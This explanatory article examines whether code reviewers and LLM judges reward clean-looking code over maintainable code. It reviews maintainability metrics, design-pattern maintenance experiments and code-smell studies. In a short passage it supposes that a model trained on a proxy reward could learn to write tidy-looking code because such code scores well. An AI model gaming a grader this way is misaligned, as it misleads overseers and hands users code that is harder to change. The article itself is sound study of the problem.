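# Do code reviewers and AI judges reward clean-looking code over maintainable code?

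## What clean-looking and maintainable mean, and how each is measured

A program that stays in use for years goes through many edits, often by people who did not write it, as bugs turn up and as customers, laws and other software change. So software teams care about how the code reads and how hard it will be to change, as well as whether it works. Code can read well and still be hard to change, though much programming advice treats the two qualities as one. The difference matters more now that language models write a great deal of code and other language models grade it.

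Surface cleanliness covers the features a reader can see at a glance: formatting, names, comments, abstraction layers and design patterns. An abstraction layer is an interface, class or function that a developer places between two parts of a program so that one can change without the other. A design pattern is a named, reusable arrangement of classes for a recurring problem. "Surface cleanliness" is not meant as a criticism, since a good name can save the next reader an hour and a well-placed layer can save a week. But the presence of these features doesn't show that they help with later changes.

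Maintainability is how easily and safely other people can change the code later, and it has an official definition. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a standard on software quality, numbered 25010, in which ISO/IEC (2023) define maintainability as a product's capability "to be modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency". They divide it into five parts:

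- modularity: a change to one component leaves the others alone
- reusability: parts of the product can serve in other systems
- analysability: a maintainer can work out what a planned change will affect, or where a fault lies
- modifiability: changes go in without new defects or a loss of quality
- testability: someone can write and run a test that settles whether the code meets a requirement

The definition describes a capability, which can be observed only when someone changes the code. People can predict from the text alone, perhaps quite well, how a change will go, but that is still a prediction. The definition also refers to "intended" maintainers, so the same code can be maintainable for its own team and hard for a newcomer to maintain. Kazman and colleagues, quoted on arc42, a site that collects definitions of software qualities, define maintainability as the amount of work it takes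 to modify, test and maintain the software, which may depend on who does it. Passing tests on the day the code is written doesn't show that it is maintainable, because a brittle fix and a well-built one can pass the same tests. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores coding agents (language models that read and edit a project with little human help) on a long series of later changes.

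### Who judges code, and when

Most code is judged before anyone has had to modify it. In code review, one developer reads another's proposed change before it enters the project. On sites such as GitHub, the proposal is a pull request, a page with the added and removed lines, a description and a comment thread. A maintainer, a developer responsible for the project, then accepts the proposal, sends it back for revision or rejects it. The maintainer can read the code and usually see some test results, but has to guess how easy the code will be to modify later.

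An LLM judge is a language model used as a grader. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering, 27 of which used them to grade generated code. A judge may score one item, compare two, or rank a longer list. The person who sets it up supplies the criteria, such as correctness or readability, and sometimes a reference solution to compare against, though many judges work without one.

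Developers train a reward model on pairs of outputs to predict which one in each pair people preferred. They then use its score to train a second model, whose outputs shift toward whatever scores well. The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for what the developers want. If the people who supplied the preferences tended to favor tidy-looking code, the reward model can learn to score such code higher, and the second model can learn to write it.

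### What the common measures count

A small function that calculates a shop's discount illustrates the measures. Orders of 100 or more get 5% off and members get 10% off, so a member who places an order of 100 or more gets 15% off.

```python
def discount(order):
    rate = 0
    if order.total >= 100:
        rate += 0.05
    if order.is_member:
        rate += 0.10
    return order.total * rate
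```

**Linter scores.** A linter is a program that checks code against style rules without running it. The manual of Pylint, a linter for Python, sorts its messages into conventions (breaches of a programming standard), refactoring hints (code smells, meaning visible features that developers take as signs of poor design), warnings, probable errors, and fatal problems that halt the check. By default Pylint combines the counts into a mark out of ten:

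$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ 10 - 10 \times \frac{5E + W + R + C}{S}\right)$$

Here $E$, $W$, $R$ and $C$ are the numbers of errors, warnings, refactoring hints and convention breaches, and $S$ is the number of statements. A fatal problem sets the score to zero. If the discount function, which has seven statements, lacks a description, the resulting Pylint message lowers the score by about 1.4 points, the same as a hint that the design is poor. Adding any sentence as the description restores those points, even if it is unhelpful.

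Dividing by size also makes small files look worse. SonarQube, a popular code checker, does something similar by dividing the estimated repair time by the estimated time to write the file. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) describes a five-line Java class that human experts thought was fine but SonarQube rated D, on a scale from A to E, because of three minor rule violations.

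**Cyclomatic complexity** is the number of independent paths through a piece of code, found in practice by counting the decisions and adding one. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the manual of a Python measurement tool, counts each `if`, `elif`, loop, `except`, `and` and `or` as one decision and does not count `else`. The discount function has two `if` statements, so its complexity is 3. Four routes run through it (no discount, bulk only, member only, both), but only three are independent, because adding the two single-discount routes and subtracting the no-discount route gives the route with both.

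The count helps testers estimate roughly how many test cases they need. It leaves out names, the difficulty of the arithmetic, and any connections between functions, so a page of formulas that is very hard to understand still scores 1 if it has no branches.

**The Maintainability Index.** Microsoft's *Code metrics values* describes this number as the "relative ease of maintaining the code". The formula that Microsoft put into its programming tool Visual Studio is

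$$\text{MI} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{100}{171}\left(171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23\,G - 16.2\ln L\right)\right)$$

where $G$ is cyclomatic complexity and $L$ is lines of code. $V$ is Halstead volume, a measure of size and vocabulary: take the total number of operators and operands in the code, and multiply it by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) sets the bands: green from 20 to 100, yellow from 10 to 19, red below 10. The company chose low thresholds on purpose, so that the tool would flag only code that was really suspicious.

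*Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"* (Van Deursen, 2014) traces the index's constants to Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister's study of several Hewlett-Packard systems from the late 1980s. The systems were written in C and Pascal and ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 lines. Engineers rated each system's maintainability from 1 to 100. Oman and Hagemeister then computed 40 metrics for each system and used regression to find the combination that best fitted the ratings. The index was therefore built to predict engineers' opinions of small programs. Tool makers have since reused the constants without refitting them.

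For most purposes, the maintainability index measures size. Before the rescaling to 100, doubling the lines of code lowers the index by 16.2 × ln 2, or 11.2 points, and doubling the Halstead volume lowers it by another 3.6. Each extra decision lowers it by 0.23, so it takes 49 extra decisions to lower it as much as doubling the lines of code does. This dependence on size is Van Deursen's main objection, since all three ingredients rise with the number of lines and a plain line count is easier to understand. Van Deursen also objects to averaging the ingredients over a system's files, because complexity tends to be concentrated in a few files and an average hides them. A reader who had used the index for years on systems of up to 750,000 lines replied that it still helps in comparing one function with another, which seems a fair defence of that modest use.

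Some versions of the maintainability index add a term for comments, $50\sin\sqrt{2.4C}$, where $C$ is the percentage of comment lines. Radon treats $C$ as an angle in degrees and converts it to radians. When 5% of the lines are comments, the term adds about 22 points before rescaling, roughly what the line-count term would add if the code were cut to a quarter of its length. The content of the comments doesn't affect the score, so these versions count a surface feature of clean-looking code as maintainability. Radon's manual calls the index "very experimental".

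**Expert ratings.** Researchers can also measure maintainability by asking developers to rate it. In the best collection of such ratings, by Schnappinger and colleagues, seventy professional developers made about 2,000 assessments of files from nine Java projects. At least three experts rated each file on a four-point scale. The experts disagreed substantially on 17% of the files, and the average expert matched the consensus 70% of the time.

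Borg and colleagues used 304 of these files to test how well automatic measures reproduce the experts' consensus. They scored each measure by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the measure ranks a randomly chosen maintainable file above a randomly chosen unmaintainable one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | AUC against the experts' consensus |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning model trained on the ratings | 0.97 |
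| CodeScene's Code Health, built from code smells | 0.95 |
| Lines of code | 0.95 |
| Maintainability Index | 0.89 |
| Average single expert | 0.83 |
| SonarQube's A–E rating | 0.60 |

All three researchers have ties to CodeScene, the company behind Code Health (one founded it, one leads its research, and one was an intern there), which is a reason for caution about Code Health's high place in the table. Those ties are less likely to explain the line count's result, since the company has little interest in showing that a free and trivial measure matches its product. Counting lines also did better than the Maintainability Index, a formula that includes the line count.

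But the ratings record only what experienced developers expect, and nobody had to test those expectations by changing the files. A high score for line counts shows that experts dislike long files, but it doesn't show whether a change to a long file takes more time than the same change to code spread over six short ones.

**Time and errors in a later change.** Maintainability can be measured directly by giving someone the code and a change request, then recording how long the work takes and what breaks. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), a draft companion standard on measurement, includes two such measures under modifiability: the actual time for a change against the expected time, and the share of changes that maintainers finish within a set period without causing an incident. The same chapter also lists static maintainability measures that need only the code's text, such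 as the share of modules under a complexity threshold and the share that conform to coding rules.

Timing real changes is slow and expensive, and no reviewer can do it before deciding on a pull request. The measured time also depends not only on the code's quality but on the developer's skill and which change the experimenter picks. The choice of change matters a good deal even for a seven-line function.

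### One discount calculation, written twice

Here is the same discount calculation with an interface, one class per rule, and a factory, which is code that creates the objects the rest of the program uses.

```python
class Rule:                          # the interface
    def rate(self, order):
        raise NotImplementedError

class BulkRule(Rule):
    def rate(self, order):
        if order.total >= 100:
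            return 0.05
        return 0

class MemberRule(Rule):
    def rate(self, order):
        if order.is_member:
            return 0.10
        return 0

def make_rules():                    # the factory
    return [cls() for cls in Rule.__subclasses__()]

def discount(order):
    return order.total * sum(r.rate(order) for r in make_rules())
```

Both versions give the same answer for every order. This one has 17 lines of code, while the single function has seven. It also looks more like engineering, because every rule is in a named function and no function is longer than four lines. Cyclomatic complexity can favor either version, depending on whether a team looks at the average per function or the total. By Radon's rules, the five functions here average 1.8 and total 9, while the single function scores 3.

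Now the shop asks for a coupon discount of 5%, on top of the others. In the single function, a developer adds two lines:

```python
    if order.has_coupon:
        rate += 0.05
```

The class version was designed for this kind of change. The developer writes a new `CouponRule` class and doesn't edit any existing code, because the factory picks up every subclass of `Rule` automatically.

Next the shop decides that the bulk and member discounts should no longer add up: a customer who qualifies for both gets only the larger. The new rule depends on the results of two others. In the single function both results are in view, and one line changes, from `rate += 0.10` to

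```python
        rate = max(rate, 0.10)
```

(The line works only because it comes right after the bulk rule. A later developer who slips another discount in between will introduce a bug, so the cheap edit has a cost of its own.)

In the class version no rule has access to any other rule's result. A tidy solution gives rules an optional group label and counts only the largest discount within a group. For that the developer has to edit `Rule`, to add the label, then `BulkRule` and `MemberRule`, to put them in the same group, and finally `discount`, to combine the rates group by group. If a "place" is a function or a class, the tally looks like this:

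| Change request | Single function | Interface, classes and factory |
|---|---|---|
| Add an independent coupon discount | 1 existing place edited | 0 existing places edited, 1 class added |
| Bulk and member discounts no longer add up | 1 existing place edited | 4 existing places edited |

The class version needs edits in fewer places for the coupon, and the single function needs fewer for the rule that ties two discounts together. These counts depend on small details. If the factory used a hand-written list of rules, the coupon would need an edit there too, and the class version would lose its advantage. A developer in a hurry could handle the second request with one edit, by naming the two classes inside `discount`, but would lose the separation that justified the classes. The number of places also doesn't measure time, since four obvious edits may take less time than one subtle one.

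The classes would probably be worthwhile if there were forty discount rules and five teams adding more every month, but if there are only two rules and they stay the same for ten years, the classes just add ten lines to read. A reviewer choosing between the versions on the day of the pull request has to guess which changes will come, because neither version contains that information.

### Three questions that evidence can answer

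Testing whether reviewers and AI judges reward clean-looking code over maintainable code requires three separate questions, each with its own kind of experiment, because the whole question is too complex to test at once.

1. **Do graders respond to the look?** An experimenter can hold a program's behaviour fixed, change its names, comments or layers, and check whether the verdict moves. Records of which pull requests maintainers accept give weaker evidence on the same point, since tidy changes may also be better changes.
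2. **Does the look predict later effort?** Here the experimenter gives developers, or coding agents, different versions of the same program, asks for the same change, and measures time and errors. The discount example is a warning about this kind of study: an experimenter who tries only coupon-like requests will find in favour of the classes.
3. **Does training amplify any gap?** This takes a comparison of what a model writes before and after training on people's or judges' approval, with some check on the code that does not come from the same graders.

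Whether graders favour tidy code has to be considered together with whether tidy code is easier to change. If it is, favouring it is a sensible shortcut, and training a model on those graders' verdicts may do good. If tidiness predicts little about how easy code is to change, the same preference is a bias. That bias does fairly little harm while it affects one pull request at a time, but it becomes serious when a model learns to write tidy-looking code because it scores well.

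## Design patterns against simpler code: the maintenance experiments

Design patterns are a good test of whether the look of code predicts the effort of changing it. Reviewers can recognise a named pattern at a glance, and advocates usually argue that patterns make later changes easier. A German team tested that claim in 1997 by timing professionals as they changed programs written with and without patterns. Other teams have since repeated the experiment, often with conflicting results.

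### The original experiment

*A Controlled Experiment in Maintenance Comparing Design Patterns to Simpler Solutions* (Prechelt, Unger and colleagues, 2001) used four small C++ programs, each in two versions that did the same job. One version used textbook design patterns, and the other had a simpler structure with only the flexibility the program needed at the time. The researchers were interested in overkill because developers who have learned a pattern may be tempted to use it on problems that don't need it.

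The participants were 29 developers from sd&m, a software company in Munich, with an average of about four years of professional experience. About half knew nothing about patterns. Each developer worked on all four programs, two in the pattern version and two in the simpler one. They changed two programs on the first morning, took a short course on patterns, and changed the other two the following afternoon. They worked from printed listings and wrote their changes by hand. Nobody told them that each program came in two versions.

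Stock Ticker sends a stream of share trades to one or more displays. Its pattern version used Observer, in which displays subscribe to the data source and the source notifies them all. The simpler version had a variable for each display and updated them one by one. The first task was to show a second display. With Observer this took a single subscribe call, but before the course the pattern group needed 46.6 minutes on average, against 18.5 for the simpler version. The researchers had expected this from people new to the pattern, but they had also expected the pattern group to be faster after the course. It was still slower, at 20 minutes against 16.2. This was one of the experiment's two surprises, because Observer looked like a reasonable choice for the program. Most of the work was understanding how the displays received their data, so the easier edit didn't save much time.

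The second task was to let users add displays while the program was running. The pattern version could already do this, and the researchers admitted that the comparison was unfair. Developers with the pattern took 15.3 minutes to work out that no change was needed, while those without it took 21.4 minutes to build the feature.

Communication Channels sends packets of data, with optional logging, compression and encryption. Its pattern version used Decorator, in which each option is a wrapper around the channel, roughly `Encrypt(Compress(Channel()))`. The simpler version was one class with a switch for each option, roughly `Channel(compress=True, encrypt=True)`. To add error correction, developers with Decorator wrote one new wrapper, while the others had to edit several places and get the order right. The Decorator group took 28.8 minutes and made no errors. The other group took 46.2 minutes,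 and 13 of its 15 members made errors. The other surprise was that Decorator helped even though its flexibility was unnecessary, and helped about as much before the course as after. The Decorator version was also longer, at 365 lines against 318, so choosing by line count alone would have favored the version that was harder to change.

Decorator did worse when developers had to create a channel with compression and encryption. They took 6.4 minutes to nest the wrappers, and 6 of 14 got it wrong, while the group without the pattern took three minutes and made no mistakes. Taken at face value, the pattern saved about 17 minutes for each new feature and added about three and a half minutes for each new channel, so it would save time overall unless developers created more than about five channels for every feature they added. Prechelt and colleagues point out that a small convenience function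 would remove most of the difficulty.

Boolean Formulas stores and prints logical expressions. Both versions used Composite, which lets formulas contain other formulas by giving a group of objects the same interface as a single object. The pattern version added Visitor, which moves each operation, such as printing, out of the formula classes into its own class. The task was to add an operation that works out whether a formula is true. Before the course, the Visitor group was slightly faster, at 47.1 minutes against 52.2, a difference that could be chance. After the course, it was clearly slower, at 42.4 minutes against 29.5. Prechelt and colleagues classed Visitor's effect as neutral, which seems generous given that the trained developers took about 13 minutes longer with it. They suspect that the untrained developers copied the existing visitors without analysing them.

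Graphics Library draws lines and circles on different devices. The pattern version used Abstract Factory, in which each device has its own class for creating the matching shapes, and the simpler version chose the shapes with switch statements in one class. The two versions were nearly the same length. Adding a plotter took 37.5 minutes with the pattern and 32 without, a difference that could again be due to chance. In a short comprehension task, the pattern group finished a few minutes sooner, but the gap disappeared when the researchers removed one very slow participant.

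### The same programs on real computers

Developers who write code on paper don't have to compile and test it, which in practice takes much of the time. Vokáč, Tichy and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in Norway with a working compiler (*A Controlled Experiment Comparing the Maintainability of Programs Designed with and without Design Patterns*, 2004). They used the same programs, with small corrections, and the same teacher gave the same course. The 44 paid participants were five students and 39 professionals from 11 companies. Software saved a copy of the code at every compilation, so the researchers could see what participants had tried as well as what they submitted. The researchers dropped five participants, four of whom knew too little C++ to do the tasks.

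Each solution got a score from 1 to 5 for correctness. For the solutions that scored at least 4, the researchers fitted this model of working time to each task:

$$\log(\text{expected time}) = \alpha + \beta P + \delta(1-P)C + \gamma PC$$

$P$ is 1 for the pattern version and 0 for the simpler one, and $C$ is 1 after the course and 0 before it. The ratio of pattern time to simpler time is $e^{\beta}$ before the course and $e^{\beta+\gamma-\delta}$ after it. After the course, developers took about half as long to add a feature to the pattern version of the Decorator program as to the simpler version (a ratio of 0.51). The method also accounts for each person doing several tasks.

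The table shows the average minutes for the first task on each program, with the pattern version's time before the simpler version's. The 2004 figures include the wrong solutions that the model leaves out.

| Program and extra pattern | Course | 1997, on paper | 2004 replication, on computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock Ticker (Observer) | before | 46.6 / 18.5 | 22 / 14 |
| | after | 20.0 / 16.2 | 14 / 26 |
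| Boolean Formulas (Visitor) | before | 47.1 / 52.2 | 108 / 129 |
| | after | 42.4 / 29.5 | 99 / 86 |
| Communication Channels (Decorator) | before | 27.5 / 46.5 | 65 / 63 |
| | after | 29.8 / 45.9 | 33 / 69 |
| Graphics Library (Abstract Factory) | before | 40.5 / 36.4 | 78 / 91 |
| | after | 33.5 / 28.1 | 127 / 105 |

The biggest reversal was in Stock Ticker. After the course, developers with Observer finished in about half the time of those without it. Before the course, the Observer developers were slower on average, but only because one of them didn't understand the pattern and built an equivalent from scratch. Vokáč and colleagues ran the 1997 data through their own model, and the two experiments still gave opposite results for Observer, so the statistical method doesn't explain the disagreement.

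Visitor did much worse than its times suggest. Before the course, only three of 12 developers used it, although the code already contained two worked examples. The others added their changes directly to the formula classes. After the course, four of ten tried Visitor and one succeeded. The average correctness score after the course was 3.0 with the pattern and 4.6 without it. An analysis of times alone would mostly have measured how long developers took to work around the pattern.

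With Decorator, every solution to the feature task was correct, both before and after the course, but only the trained developers were faster. The oddest result was for Abstract Factory, where people who had taken the course spent 62% longer on the pattern version than people who had not. The researchers attribute this to the course being too short, so that some participants tried to use a pattern they only half understood. That is plausible, but with nine people in each group, a few slow participants could have had much the same effect. Only five of the replication's 20 hypothesis tests were statistically significant.

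### Joint replications and the pooled analysis

Researchers in several countries then agreed to run the experiment at their own universities and pool the data, since one team can rarely recruit enough developers. Freie Universität Berlin's *Replication of "PatMain"*, the project's instruction page, describes the design. Each participant changed two programs on a computer, one with patterns and one without, choosing to work in C++, C# or Java. Participants took no course and instead rated their knowledge of each pattern on a seven-step scale, from "never heard of it" to "used it many times".

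The organisers kept the Decorator and Abstract Factory programs and by default left out Observer, which they called "relatively uninteresting", and Visitor, which they called "overly difficult". This made the experiment shorter, but it also removed the pattern on which the earlier studies had disagreed most (Observer) and the one that had done worst (Visitor). The later results therefore don't cover patterns that confuse most of the people who work with them.

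Four teams published reports in 2011, all under the title *Design Patterns in Software Maintenance*:

- In Berlin, Prechelt and Liesenberg (2011) got one statistically significant result: developers extended the graphics program faster in its simpler version, as in 1997.
- In Alabama, Nanthaamornphong and Carver (2011) found that patterns improved neither maintainability nor understanding among graduate students, even though the students had studied diagrams of the designs beforehand.
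- In Madrid, Juristo and Vegas (2011) found results inconsistent with the original.
- At Brigham Young University in Utah, Krein, Pratt and colleagues (2011) reported results that partly confirmed and partly contradicted it.

FORRT's *A controlled experiment in maintenance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Berlin and Utah results as mixed and the Madrid result as failed. It leaves out the Alabama study.

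The Madrid failure shouldn't count for much. Eight master's students took part at home, but only six produced usable data, because one lost an internet connection and another gave up for lack of pattern knowledge. Some were interrupted while being timed, and nobody graded their work for correctness. Three of the six have recorded times of under ten seconds for adding a plotter, which can't be right. Juristo and Vegas acknowledge that the times were inaccurate and that they had very few data points.

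The pooled analysis in *A Multi-Site Joint Replication of a Design Patterns Experiment* (Krein, Prechelt and colleagues, 2016) is a better guide. It combines earlier studies with new runs of the experiment at four universities, covering 126 participants from five universities and 12 companies. The effect of patterns still differed between studies and between sites, so the researchers tested possible moderators (variables that change the size or direction of an effect), including developers' experience and knowledge of patterns.

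The Norwegian figures for Decorator show how differences in training can make studies seem to conflict even when each is right about its own participants. Untrained developers were two minutes slower with the pattern, while trained ones were 36 minutes faster. If that held everywhere, a study of untrained developers would find no benefit, a study of trained developers would find a large one, and a study with an even mix would find an average saving of 17 minutes, which describes neither group.

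After accounting for developers' knowledge and experience, Krein, Prechelt and colleagues concluded that Decorator is better for maintenance than the simpler solution if the developer has at least some prior knowledge of the pattern. Abstract Factory and its simpler alternative were mostly equivalent, and developers needed more knowledge or experience to benefit from Abstract Factory than from Decorator.

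These conclusions fit the earlier data fairly well. The researchers tested the original hypotheses in the ordinary way, but they analyzed moderators only after seeing that the results disagreed. With enough candidate variables, one will often fit the differences by luck. Knowledge of patterns wasn't randomly assigned at the new sites either, and people who know more patterns may simply be better programmers. The 12 companies are probably the one from Munich and the 11 from the Norwegian study. If so, the new participants were all recruited through universities, so professional experience is hard to separate from which experiment a person took part in.

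Wilson (2016), reviewing the pooled study, thinks its conclusions about two patterns matter less than its demonstration that researchers can rigorously test claims about software design. Wilson also calls the result "less rousing than the rhetoric found in many popular books".

### Is the pattern a good default?

Prechelt and colleagues ended their 2001 paper by advising readers to use the pattern when in doubt. A later chapter published by O'Reilly concluded that patterns added some overhead, but that easier maintenance justified it in most cases.

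The measured times give this advice little support. The pattern version was faster in seven of the 16 comparisons in the table above. Many of the differences are too small to mean much, but a good default should be faster more often than that. The correctness results support the advice better. In Norway, people working with Observer or Decorator generally made fewer mistakes, although those working with Visitor made more.

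The advice was based mainly on the idea that unexpected requirements often turn up and a pattern leaves room for them. The researchers say their experiment deliberately ignored that benefit. The advice may still be right, but it rests on their judgment about how software changes. The tasks were also mostly the kind that patterns are designed for, such as adding a display, a device or a wrapper (like the coupon in the discount example).

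One Norwegian task did conflict with the design. A fictional "incompetent manager" wanted a method renamed in a single formula class, which broke the interface that all the formula classes shared. Developers working on the Visitor version took 26 minutes before the course and 24 after it, compared with 13 and 14 for the simpler version, and their solutions scored lower. The groups had only six to eight people, so the numbers are rough. Still, a pattern can make some unexpected changes, like this one, harder.

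Vokáč and colleagues give more cautious advice, which the evidence supports better. They found that patterns such as Observer and Decorator generally do little harm even when developers don't fully understand them, but a complex pattern like Visitor can confuse developers even when the original programmer used it properly. A team that doesn't know who will maintain its code therefore has good reason to avoid Visitor. A reviewer can infer little about later maintenance effort just from seeing that code uses a pattern, because the effect depends heavily on which pattern it is, who will change the code and what they will have to change.

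### What small programs can show

The programs were about 280 to 680 lines long, and most tasks took between a few minutes and two hours. At that size, researchers can keep behaviour the same in both versions, give many people the same change and check every answer. They can show that a particular structure confuses people, as Visitor did, or prevents a particular kind of mistake, as Decorator did. Both versions came with equivalent documentation, so the comparison tests the effect of structure but not of good names or helpful comments.

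Vokáč and colleagues expect larger programs to change the size of these effects but not their direction, since big changes usually consist of small ones. That may hold for Visitor, because a confusing structure is unlikely to get clearer in a bigger program. The argument is less convincing for Observer. A developer can read all of a 279-line program in a few minutes, so being able to skip most of it saves little time. In a program of 300,000 lines, the same separation could save days. But large programs also combine many patterns and are often poorly documented, while these participants had clean listings and existing features to copy.

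The tasks also measured people's first encounter with a program. In 1997 the untrained developers spent an extra 28 minutes on their first change to the Observer version. Someone who changes that program every week would spend most of that extra time only once, and might then benefit from the easier edits for years. Nobody in these experiments worked on a program long enough to test this.

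## Do other marks of clean code predict maintenance effort?

Most advice on clean code is about small classes with one job each, no code smells, clear names and a tidy layout, rather than design patterns. Researchers have compared several of these marks with how long people take to change code or how well they understand it. The links are weaker than the advice implies, and one reverses depending on who does the work.

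### Many small classes, or one in charge

Object-oriented programs divide their work among classes, and textbooks generally recommend spreading it widely. In a delegated design, each class has a few duties and calls on other classes for the rest. In a centralized design, one class makes most of the decisions and the others are simple helpers. Erik Arisholm and Dag Sjøberg published an experiment in 2004 comparing the two styles in a Java program for a coffee machine.

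Arisholm's lecture slides, *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, describe both versions class by class. The centralized version has seven classes. One of them, `FrontPanel`, holds the price and ingredients of every drink, coordinates payment and controls what the dispensers pour. The delegated version has twelve classes. `FrontPanel` still coordinates payment, but it delegates the drink to a `Product`, which has its own price and a `Recipe` that controls what the dispensers pour. A reader can find most of how the machine makes a cup of coffee in one class of the centralized version, but has to follow calls from class to class in the delegated version.

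Experts liked the delegated version. The slides quote Alistair Cockburn, a well-known writer on software design, who called it "robust with respect to change". Rebecca Wirfs-Brock, another design expert, said delegated designs in general feel like "object design at its best", while centralized ones feel like old-fashioned procedural code dressed up as objects.

The participants were 27 undergraduates, 32 graduate students and 99 professional consultants (31 junior, 32 intermediate and 36 senior). The researchers randomly assigned the people at each level to one of the two versions. Everyone did the same pretest task, which let the researchers adjust for skill, and then used ordinary Java tools to make four changes, each building on the one before. *The Effect of Task Order on the Maintainability of Object-Oriented Software* (Wang and Arisholm, 2007), a follow-up using the same program, reports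 that the program was about 400 lines long and that both versions had similar names, coding style and amounts of comments. The experiment therefore tests structure on its own.

On average, the delegated version took longer to change and ended up with more defects. The disadvantage was largest for undergraduates and junior consultants, and only the senior consultants seemed able to benefit from the delegated design. Arisholm's explanation is that novices understand a program by tracing its steps in their heads, which is harder when the steps are in many places, while experts don't need to trace as much. If so, Cockburn and Wirfs-Brock judged the design correctly for experts like themselves.

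Other experiments in the series support the result for beginners. *Educational Approach to an Experiment in a Software Architecture Course* (Wang, Arisholm and Jaccheri, 2007) describes a 1999 run in which 48 students worked on paper and needed much more effort to change the delegated version correctly. In a later run, where 66 students started with the hardest task, the delegated version was still at a disadvantage, but a smaller one.

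A follow-up tested pair programming, in which two people share a computer. On the delegated version, junior pairs produced 149% more correct solutions than juniors working alone, compared with only 32% more on the centralized version. This would make sense if juniors struggle mainly to understand the delegated design, since a partner can help with that. The comparison is rough because the pairs took part about three years after the individuals, and participants were not randomly assigned to work in pairs.

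The evidence that senior developers benefit is weaker because it comes from 19 people with the delegated version and 17 with the centralized one. As in the pattern experiments, the program was very small and new to all the participants. Still, the result suggests a problem with code review, because senior developers often review code that junior developers will later change. A senior reviewer may approve a delegated design after correctly judging that a senior developer could change it easily, but the junior developer who has to change it might find it difficult.

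### Code smells and file size

Linters and other checkers look for code smells, on the assumption that smelly code takes longer to change. Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues tested this assumption on real work in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (2013). Four companies had each built a web-based system from the same requirements. The systems ran side by side for two years, until changes in the underlying platform meant they all needed updating.

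The researchers hired six professional developers from the Czech Republic and Poland, at a total cost of about €50,000. Each was to do three tasks on one system and then repeat them on another. Two tasks adapted the system to the new platform, and the third added a feature that users had asked for. A plug-in in the developers' editor recorded how long they spent on each file, 189 hours in all. Two commercial tools had already counted 12 kinds of smell in the files, including these three:

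- Feature Envy: a method that makes more use of another class's data than of its own
- God Class: a class that takes on too many responsibilities
- Refused Bequest: a subclass that doesn't want or need everything it inherits

The researchers then fitted a regression, which estimates how effort varies with each factor while holding the others fixed. In its fullest form, it looks like this:

$$\log(\text{effort}) = \text{developer} + \text{system} + \text{round} + \sum_{k=1}^{12}\beta_k\log(\text{smell}_k) + \gamma\log(\text{file size}) + \delta\log(\text{changes})$$

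"Round" is whether the system was the developer's first or second, and "changes" counts the revisions of the file that the developer saved to the project's history. A positive $\beta_k$ means files with more of smell $k$ took more time. The table shows the results as the researchers added factors. Its last three columns give the estimates of $\beta$, with an asterisk marking those significant at the 5% level.

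| Factors in the model | Variation in effort explained | Feature Envy | God Class | Refused Bequest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, system, round | 15% | | | |
| The same plus 12 smells | 36% | 0.72* | 1.4* | −0.76* |
| The same plus file size | 42% | 0.37* | 0.71 | −0.81* |
| The same plus number of changes | 58% | 0.02 | 0.57 | −0.65* |

None of the 12 code smells was significantly associated with more effort after adjusting for file size and the number of changes. Smelly files seemed to take more work before these adjustments, but they were also about twice as long as the clean ones, and long files take more work anyway. Adjusting for file size alone cut the estimates for Feature Envy and God Class by about half. The final model explained 58% of the variation in effort with or without the smells. Using file size in place of the smells explained 38%, slightly more than the 12 smells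 together.

Files with Refused Bequest took less time, the only significant result left in the final model. This result is probably best ignored, because testing 12 smells will produce one that strong by chance about one time in ten, and 17 of the 26 cases were in a single system.

Adjusting for file size is clearly right if the question is whether smells add anything to a simple line count. Adjusting for the number of changes is more debatable. Sjøberg and colleagues treat that number as a sign of how well the developer worked. But if a messy file takes five attempts to fix instead of two, the extra attempts are part of the effort the mess causes, and the adjustment hides them. The model that adjusts only for size avoids this problem, and in that model Feature Envy is still associated with somewhat more effort. The result is barely statistically significant, though, and with 12 smells there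 is about a 40% chance that at least one would show an equally strong result by luck.

The evidence is also stronger for some smells than for others. Feature Envy appeared 113 times, so its final estimate of almost zero is fairly informative. There were only 11 God Classes, and their final estimate is still quite high but very uncertain. The smell most relevant to abstraction layers, using a class directly when the code could use an interface, appeared only nine times, but its effect came close to significance in the direction expected from clean-code advice. The paper's conclusion that all 12 smells are harmless for effort in its setting goes a little beyond these data.

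Another limit is that the researchers measured effort file by file. A method with Feature Envy depends on another class, so some of the extra time it causes may be spent in that class's file. The changes were also the first major ones since the systems went into use, and smells may do more harm after several rounds of maintenance.

The results don't support splitting up long files. In the model that adjusts for size but not for changes, a file twice as long took about 1.7 times as much work. Because that is less than double, splitting a file in two would raise the expected total work by about 18% if a task affects both halves. The four systems show a similar pattern. Two of them had about the same amount of code, one in 58 files averaging 180 lines and the other in 127 files averaging 89 lines. After an adjustment for practice, the system with longer files took 17 hours on average, compared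 with 28 for the one with shorter files.

Different companies wrote those two systems and only three developers worked on each, so the gap could have other causes. But it is some of the only evidence on whether experts are right to mark down long files. They seem to be right that a long file takes more work than a short one, but here the same code took more work when it was split into several short files. The researchers connect this to the coffee machine, where junior and intermediate consultants also did better when more of the code was in one place.

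### Cleaning up old code

Comparing files that already differ doesn't show what would happen if someone cleaned up a particular file. Ammerlaan (2014), in *Effects of Refactoring on Productivity in Relation to Code Understandability*, tested this at a company with legacy code, old code that the business still depends on. Developers did small coding tasks on components that had gone through a "clean code" refactoring, which restructures code without changing the program's behaviour. Ammerlaan expected productivity to improve immediately. Some of the refactored code was easier to understand, but some was harder.

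The resulting paper, *Old Habits Die Hard* (2015), suggests that refactoring can slow developers down in the short term if the new style differs from the one they have grown attached to. That is plausible, and it would mean that the penalty fades as they get used to the new style. But this explains a result that nobody expected, and a simpler explanation is possible. Clean-code advice often tells developers to break code into smaller pieces, and the coffee-machine experiment suggests that this can make a program harder to follow even for people with no old habit to unlearn. Small tasks done soon after a refactoring can't separate the two explanations, so researchers would have to time the same developers again after some months with the new code.

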